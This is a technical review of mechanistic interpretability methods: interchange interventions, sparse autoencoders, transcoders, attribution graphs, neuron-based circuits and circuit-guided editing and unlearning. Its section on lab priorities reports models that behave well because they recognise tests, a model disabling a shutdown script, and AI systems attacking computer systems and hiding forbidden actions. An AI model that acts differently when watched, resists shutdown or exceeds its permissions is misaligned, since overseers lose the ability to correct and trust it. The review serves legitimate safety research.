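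Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small's MLPs. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activations can't affect anything later. They removed the part of a learned direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along what remained. If the original effect was genuine, most of it should survive. They also patched the whole component, which changes every direction together as a real input would.

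They used DAS to find directions in layer 8 that record which name comes first in an IOI prompt, then patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. In the table, 0% means that the logit difference didn't change, and above 100% means that the model favoured the other name on average:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
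| The part that can affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction fails both checks, since its effect mostly disappears without the unused part and patching the whole MLP shifts the output slightly toward the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both, although its unused part could only be approximated because later components together read every direction in the stream.

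These tests used different names, objects and templates from the training prompts, so simple memorisation doesn't explain the MLP result. In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names. They still found a direction that changed the answer, and its effect was even stronger.

They consider another explanation, that the MLP really does carry the name order in two directions whose effects cancel. They think this is less likely because the random-weight result shows that such directions exist without any learning, and because near-exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every earlier component's output must pass through, and confirming a direction's role with other evidence.

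### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test also rejects good directions. Their example is $h_3$ in the three-unit network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

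This result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues do, returns the output to 5. This improves the loss, although Wu and colleagues say it makes the loss worse. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the test can tell good directions from bad ones. Wu and colleagues are right more generally that activations can vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation may lose some of its effect under the test.

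Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets about 92% of these prompts right, and they would call that a failed search. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer, for instance when the right name's probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that halves the logit difference matters because three like it would reverse the answer.

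Makelov and colleagues also reported the problem in factual recall, where they trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that this training may have produced a direction that only returns the source prompt's answer, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 small stores the name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The output of layer 8's attention block reached about 48%, but no single head scored above roughly 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, two of the S-inhibition heads, scored below 20% even when tested together. Testing heads one at a time would have missed this variable because the layer's heads carry it jointly.

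*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cautions that the successful direction's effect can overstate how much the network normally relies on it, because DAS looks for directions that change the output strongly. Patching this direction has an effect of 140.7%, larger than the 123.6% from patching the entire residual stream. Checking that the patch isn't unusually large doesn't rule this problem out, because a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than replacing all of it.

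### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS restricts the alignment map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that no layer loses information about the input. Every layer must also have some activation that leads to each possible answer, and the network must be large enough to give each variable a place. The map can then work like a lookup table:

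1. Give every activation that occurs on a real input a new set of coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the input.
2. Assign one coordinate to the variable. It contains the variable's value, because it contains everything about the input.
3. Swap that coordinate with one from another input. This creates a combination that no real input produces, so the map is still free to send it anywhere.
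4. Send it to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

In the addition example, the swapped coordinate identifies (4, 5, 6) and the others identify (1, 3, 5). The map can therefore compute that the answer should be 14 and produce an activation on which the network outputs 14. Because the map does the calculation, the network only has to be capable of outputting the answer. The map could just as easily match an algorithm that first computes $b+c$.

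Training may not find such a map even though one provably exists, so Sutter and colleagues repeated DAS with reversible neural networks as maps. On the pair-matching task, rotations had failed in the third layer, but the nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. They also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights. IIA stayed near 50% for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object, probably because the maps were too small to learn the alignment.

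The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, recording whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training. The theorem applies only to networks that can do the task, so it doesn't cover the results from untrained models and early checkpoints.

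Restricting the map to rotations removes most of this freedom. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rotation's IIA rose roughly with the model's own accuracy, though it was sometimes higher. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for rotations but say they can't justify it formally. Other studies have found that networks store some information nonlinearly, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, so a rule that allows only rotations and single directions could miss real variables.

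Another restriction is to test the maps on new data. The nonlinear maps worked on new prompts, but they failed when those prompts used names that hadn't appeared in training. This failure would be expected if a map had memorised how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable.

Researchers faced a similar problem with powerful probes. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise and penalising complex probes, but never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty here and recommend deciding case by case. If a researcher has good reason to think the network stores a variable linearly, it is sensible to limit the map to rotations. Otherwise, they can report how IIA changes as the map becomes more complex, and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, as Cao and colleagues did with masks.

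## Circuits built from learned features in larger models

An interchange intervention tests a variable that a researcher has already thought of. To discover variables nobody has guessed, researchers need nodes with readable meanings, and whole heads and MLPs are usually too coarse. For example, one of the induction heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied also repeats proper nouns. An MLP layer can contain thousands of neurons, so if ablating the layer has a large effect, researchers still learn little about which computation mattered.

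Using single neurons as the nodes of a circuit didn't seem to help, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are active at a time, a network can give each concept its own direction and still work despite some interference. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Researchers use dictionary methods to try to recover these directions, which then serve as the nodes.

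### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+\epsilon(x)$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, measures how active it is. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training reduces the error while penalising feature activity, so most features stay at zero on any one input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or at the words it makes more likely.

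An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx b+\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top x+c_i)\,d_i$$

Feature $i$ reads from the residual stream along direction $e_i$, applies a ReLU, which changes negative numbers to 0, and writes the result back along $d_i$. If feature 2 is in a later layer than feature 1, the strength of their direct connection is the fixed number $e_2^\top d_1$, ignoring layer normalisation. Researchers can therefore trace signals between features without approximating the MLP's own nonlinearity.

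In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) writes that he underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only has to describe activations, but a transcoder replaces part of the model's computation, so it can produce the right output by a different method than the model uses.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used SAE features as the nodes of a circuit. They applied SAEs to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia, each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions.

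Each node is one feature at one token position, or the SAE's error at that position. Because the errors are included, splitting activations into features doesn't change the model's output. Marks and colleagues estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients, the idea behind EAP-IG, and kept the nodes whose effects were above a threshold. They selected edges in a similar way.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They set nodes outside the circuit to their mean values. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma recovered most of the behaviour. When they used neurons as nodes instead, recovering half of the behaviour took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

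Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the features, because an error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector of unexplained numbers. Removing the residual-stream error nodes badly damaged the model's performance, while removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test prompts used different words.

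Marks and colleagues closely examined circuits small enough to label by hand. They used prompts such as "The girls that the teacher sees", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Both models seemed to use two routes. In one, features that detect the subject's number promote matching verbs directly. In the other, features that detect the end of the clause help move the number information to that position. Gemma also has features that track a noun's number until its phrase ends.

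These circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each had a faithfulness of 0.21. They are easy to read but account for only about a fifth of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues also built circuits for thousands of automatically discovered behaviours, such as predicting commas in dates, and used features to edit a classifier.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs use transcoder features to explain a model's output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method has six steps:

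1. **Replace the MLPs.** Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. **Freeze attention.** Run the original model on the prompt, and store where each head attends and how much each layer normalisation rescales its input. The replacement model uses these stored values.
3. **Add the errors.** At each layer and position, add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
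4. **Compute the edges.** With attention and normalisation frozen, the signals between features are linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, including those through attention heads.
5. **Prune.** Remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, directly or through other nodes.
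6. **Label and test.** Group features with similar meanings, then change their activity in the original model and check whether the output and later features respond as the graph predicts.

As a made-up example of step 4, suppose a "Texas" feature receives 1.5 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.4 from a "state" feature and −0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 1.7, and "Dallas" is the main reason it is active. These numbers are exact for the replacement model at this prompt, but they may not describe the original model.

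Step 3 makes the replacement match the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also ran a replacement without error terms or frozen attention. For an 18-layer model, the replacement built with their largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original about half the time.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. The words "capital" and "state" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a weaker direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to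 combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and replaced them with features from a similar prompt about Oakland, which is in California. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention. As in an interchange intervention, the hypothesis predicted a specific new answer for each swap.

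Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model does.

### When the replacement uses a different method

Olah's toy study shows how a transcoder can give the right answer for the wrong reason. The model it imitates computes the absolute value of each input number, using two neurons per number:

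$$|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on ordinary inputs learns almost exactly these features. Olah then repeated one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognises $p$ and writes out the whole answer:

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p^\top x-b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The original model does not treat $p$ specially. The transcoder learned a memorised feature for $p$ because it was trained to keep few features active, and this single feature can replace the three that would otherwise be active.

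The output for $p$ is correct but the connections are wrong, so comparing outputs on that input won't reveal the problem. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$. On $p$, the feature's activity is 3 − 2 = 1. Lowering the first input by 0.1 lowers the activity to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs that the feature writes. In the original model, only the first output would change. A graph built from this transcoder would show the second output depending on the first and third inputs, though in the original model it depends on neither.

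Olah notes that a transcoder can't differ arbitrarily from the model, because it has to predict the real result at each layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders may weaken this constraint, since one feature can write to many later layers and skip steps the model carries out in between.

As a remedy, Olah tried penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. A Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. He warns that the result is preliminary, and that an exact match may be undesirable in a real model because superposition would blur the model's Jacobian.

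Testing features in the original model catches only some of these errors. Swapping the Texas features for California features shows that later layers use the state information as the graph predicts, but it doesn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas. A researcher has to test that step by suppressing the earlier features and measuring whether the Texas features weaken.

Attribution graphs that freeze attention also can't explain why a head attends where it does. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend to Mary instead of John. An attribution graph could show a name mover copying "Mary", but not how the S-inhibition heads directed its attention there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) partly addresses this. A head's attention score depends on the product of a query and a key, so the paper splits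 the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. This can explain why a head attends to a position, but it adds many more interactions to interpret.

The error terms are not small, either. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Feature circuits need dictionaries at many layers, which can make the predictions even worse. Adding the errors back restores the output, but whatever passes through them remains unexplained.

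### The case for using neurons

Neurons are parts of the original model, so they have no reconstruction error. They had seemed too hard to interpret, and the large neuron circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits* appeared to confirm this. But Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream. Many of these don't come directly from a nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect them to have a meaning of their own.

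*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead used the units inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity, and found that circuits built from them were as sparse as those built from SAE features. On the same kind of subject-verb agreement task, about 100 of these neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. The choice of neurons alone can't explain the difference between this result and the 1,500 neurons in Pythia, since the models and methods also differed. Still, the result considerably weakens the earlier comparison.

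Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, released by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues more broadly that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped publish. In InceptionV1, the image classifier from *Zoom In*, he and Olah had found a car feature that seemed to be spread across dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car signal from those neurons, but Cammarata now reports that none do. He also says that ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

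Cammarata thinks that most of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses are extensions of its original role. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. (A neuron's strong positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) He acknowledges that these figures depend on which weak activations count and how broadly one defines a job.

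Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more systematic evidence from another Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
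| Predict whether a neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate its strong activations, token by token | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it |
| Write text to activate it | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

The first test is easy to pass because it uses random text as the comparison. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" separates passages about Colorado from most random passages, even if the neuron responds to only some mentions. The simulation test is harder, but it covers only the range where neurons fire strongly. Bushnaq's warning about loss also applies, since a small rise in loss can mean a larger decline in ability.

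In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. Both answers contain "John", the word the neuron promotes. In their samples, neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could write one concept in one context and use it for a different purpose in another.

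They also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, most of them related to that fact, so a neuron circuit can be readable without being small. In their second post, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

The choice between neurons and dictionary features as nodes may also depend on the part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise. She also points out that parameter decomposition found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons. If she is right, researchers could use neurons as nodes in MLPs but might still need a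 dictionary for the residual stream.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the strong criticism of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems just as hard. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. The later experiments answer part of Potts's objection by testing descriptions of individual neurons, but they don't answer Hilton's. Even if every neuron were described, researchers would still have to explain how millions of them work together and how attention moves information between them.

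### How laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced the change on 1 December 2025. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

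Nanda and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that newer models show behaviour worth studying directly, including signs of scheming and of recognising tests. The second is that reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, for which they cite self-repair, superposition across layers, and dictionary errors that show no sign of disappearing. They also note that existing methods struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools.

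The team's experience with SAEs influenced the decision. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how well they reconstructed activations, but it learned more by testing them on practical tasks. The team had hoped that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. SAEs did help researchers notice things they hadn't thought to look for. The team reduced its SAE work because the benefits didn't justify the effort, though it didn't consider the method useless.

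Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and a clearer prompt solved the problem without any analysis of the model's internals.

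Nanda and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods first, though they consider attribution graphs a standard tool when trained transcoders are already available. They are more sceptical of projects on GPT-2 small, the source of much of the evidence about circuits, because its quirks may not carry over to current models. One commenter replied that people who make major scientific discoveries can rarely say in advance how their work will be useful. The team accepts that this may be true and wants some researchers to keep pursuing basic science, but thinks too many already do.

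On 3 December 2026, Anthropic described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its team had mainly aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how they interact, but over the previous year it moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and studying how models think and generalise.

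Lindsey gives more urgent reasons than DeepMind did. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. People who read a model's text may therefore miss more of what matters. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions.

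*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one of Anthropic's newer tools, which describes activations in words instead of producing a circuit. The researchers train one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful explanations, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

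## Editing or removing a sub-task through its circuit

If a circuit carries out one sub-task, changing the circuit should affect that sub-task and little else. Researchers have used this idea to correct factual errors in models and to remove biases and dangerous knowledge. They have also treated successful edits as evidence that they had found the right circuit. However, edits in many different places in a model can often produce the same change in behaviour, which weakens that evidence.

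### The procedure

1. **Find the circuit for the sub-task, using several wordings.** In one example from *Query Circuits* (2025), 23 edges were missing only from the circuit for the original wording of a prompt. An edit based on that wording alone would have left them untouched.
2. **Find what the circuit shares with tasks the model should keep.** Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't simply delete every component they had found for CSS, because many are also active on other text. They shortlisted components that fire often on CSS and rarely elsewhere. Removing these made the model worse at CSS but left other languages unchanged.
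3. **Edit the model.** Either ablate the parts specific to the sub-task, or freeze everything else and train only those parts.
4. **Measure the result.** Check that the sub-task is gone, that other abilities remain, and that rewording the question doesn't bring the old answer back. Then retrain the model on some of the removed material and see whether the rest returns. If it does, the edit had only hidden it.

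Step 2 often limits what an edit can achieve. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. All three methods could remove more, with less collateral damage, when the model's representations were more separate. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared circuits for 200 facts in GPT-2 Large and found that they overlap far more than random sets of the same size. The paper suggests reusing parts of old circuits to speed up new searches, but the overlap also makes it harder to change one fact alone. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) tries to reduce such interference by training the model to move the circuits for different reasoning patterns apart before editing them.

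### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used feature circuits to edit a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. Their method, SHIFT, relies on a person to decide which features are irrelevant to the task.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" added a simple classifier to Pythia-70M and another to Gemma-2-2B, and trained both to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifiers could succeed by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

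Marks and colleagues found a feature circuit for each classifier and read the texts that activated each feature. They judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's to be irrelevant to profession, and set them to zero. They then retrained the classifiers on the same biased data, keeping those features at zero. The table shows how often the output matched the person's profession and, in brackets, their gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time.

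| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% (87.4%) | 67.7% (81.9%) |
| Random features removed | 61.8% (87.5%) | 67.3% (82.3%) |
| SHIFT | 88.5% (54.0%) | 76.0% (51.5%) |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% (52.0%) | 95.0% (52.4%) |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% (49.4%) | 95.0% (50.6%) |

SHIFT almost eliminated the gender cue in both models, but it also damaged Gemma's ability to recognise professions. Retraining repaired the damage without bringing the cue back, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data. This is only a mild test of whether the cue can return, because the retraining changed just the final classifier.

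The random control is also a weak test, because most SAE features are zero on any given text, so removing 55 at random would probably do nothing whatever the features meant. In a more informative comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to pick the features with the largest effect on gender predictions, and removed as many as SHIFT had. Accuracy was 88.5% for Pythia and 80.8% for Gemma, so human judgement had done about as well without those labels. Removing neurons chosen in the same way gave only 75.5% and 65.1%, because the neurons most involved in detecting gender also helped to detect profession.

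*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy. In another model, a classifier that read only the word vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 92.7% after gender-related words were deleted from the biased training data. The same kind of classifier scored 89% when trained on unbiased data. SHIFT's success therefore doesn't show that it can remove a cue that depends on context. SHIFT's advantage over deleting words is that nobody has to know the cue in advance.

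SHIFT also removes gender information that a model might need for other purposes. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller tested whether a model can lose a stereotype but still recognise the group it concerns. In Gemma-2-9B, removing selected SAE features reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's accuracy at recognising names.

### Swapping two code completions

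Vigouroux and Sharkey also used parameter decomposition to edit a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its word vectors. They found 248 components for their numpy and pandas prompts, which the model normally completes with "np" and "pd". Some components mattered for only one prompt and others for both.

Removing the components specific to one prompt erased the model's completion of that prompt, while the KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.01 on ordinary text. The edit's precision depended on including ordinary text in the decomposition's training data.

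They then tried to swap the completions by exchanging the output directions of numpy and pandas components while leaving their input directions unchanged. They did this for two pairs of components in layer 9, one in the attention block and one in the MLP, after adjusting for strength. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in real code. Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where "np" or "pd" was appropriate in another context.

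The swap is stronger evidence than the deletion because the decomposition wasn't trained to make swaps possible. Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried it only on these two pairs, so they didn't select a success from many attempts. But they expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit than these short, memorised completions.

### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that changing a component can change the behaviour, but not that the component normally produces the behaviour or that an edit elsewhere would have failed.

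In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a chosen location by adapting a method for aligning language models. In their example, editing seemed to confirm the location, but the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. Their criticism applies most strongly when researchers optimise the edit to produce the result they want. In the numpy and pandas swap, the hypothesis largely determined the edit in advance, which left less room to tune it towards the desired result.

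Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding a fact helps to choose where to edit it. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising. It adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer, the tracing effect is

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

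A score of 1 means restoring the layers brings back the original probability. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then used ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated the edit at nine layers.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13.

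These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

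They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact, and some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, since it may correctly show where a fact's information is carried even if an edit works best elsewhere.

### Editing where the model looks up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that where a model is edited matters more when the test is harder. Earlier work had divided factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs add information about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later components turn that information into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to select those in the extraction stage. An edit there can block one way of getting the answer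 but leave the information available by other routes.

Guo and colleagues edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sports the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport and looked for layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained only the MLPs in those layers. For comparison, they trained equally large sets of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random. They also trained the whole model.

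The edits differed most on multiple-choice questions, a new format to which only the lookup edits carried over well. After lookup edits, the model gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than after any other edit. To test whether the removed information could be recovered, Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the removed information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

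Probes also found less of the original information after lookup edits, but this is weaker evidence because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the layers. The recovery test distinguished the methods on only one task. Whichever weights the team edited, retraining easily restored the old answers when the edit changed the sport of every athlete in a category, and restored almost nothing on a more varied set of facts.

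The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether an edit changes the answer to a prompt, and edits to many different layers can do that. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old fact can still be recovered after an edit, either by asking another question or by training the model further. Together, the results support locating a stage of the computation by its function, but not using causal tracing to choose a separate layer for each fact.

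Neither study established for certain where the facts were stored. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this by choosing which weights will store specific information before training the model on it. Researchers can then check whether a method finds those weights, not just whether it agrees with another method.

### Separating what to forget from what to keep

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the second step of the procedure as a logic problem. It finds one circuit for the material to forget and another for a task to keep, then works out whether the inputs to each component combine as AND or OR. Each weight matrix in an MLP or attention head, which the paper calls a "neuron", gets the value 1 if it should stay the same and 0 if it should change. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that switch the "forget" circuit off and leave the "keep" circuit on.

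Suppose the forget circuit works if A *or* B works, and the keep circuit needs both B *and* C. Switching off the forget circuit requires changing both A and B, but preserving the keep circuit requires leaving B and C alone. A is therefore safe to change, but B is in conflict. If the forget circuit had needed both A *and* B, changing A alone would have switched it off without conflict. CLUE first trains units like A to forget, then trains units like B to forget the unwanted material while preserving the other task.

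Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on two 7-billion-parameter models. In this example, the model had to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks but keep its ability to classify the sentiment of film reviews:

| Version | Weights changed | Cyberattack questions | Sentiment | Seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 55.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Train all weights | 100% | 32.8% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
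| WAGLE, an earlier localisation method | 90% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 26.7% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

On the cyberattack questions, CLUE brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. Sentiment accuracy rose because the second stage trains on that task. But average accuracy on seven other tests, including science questions and common sense, fell from 62.4% to 38.8%, not far above what guessing would score. CLUE did less damage than the alternatives, but it didn't isolate the sub-task, because it changed more than half the weights and severely damaged unrelated abilities.

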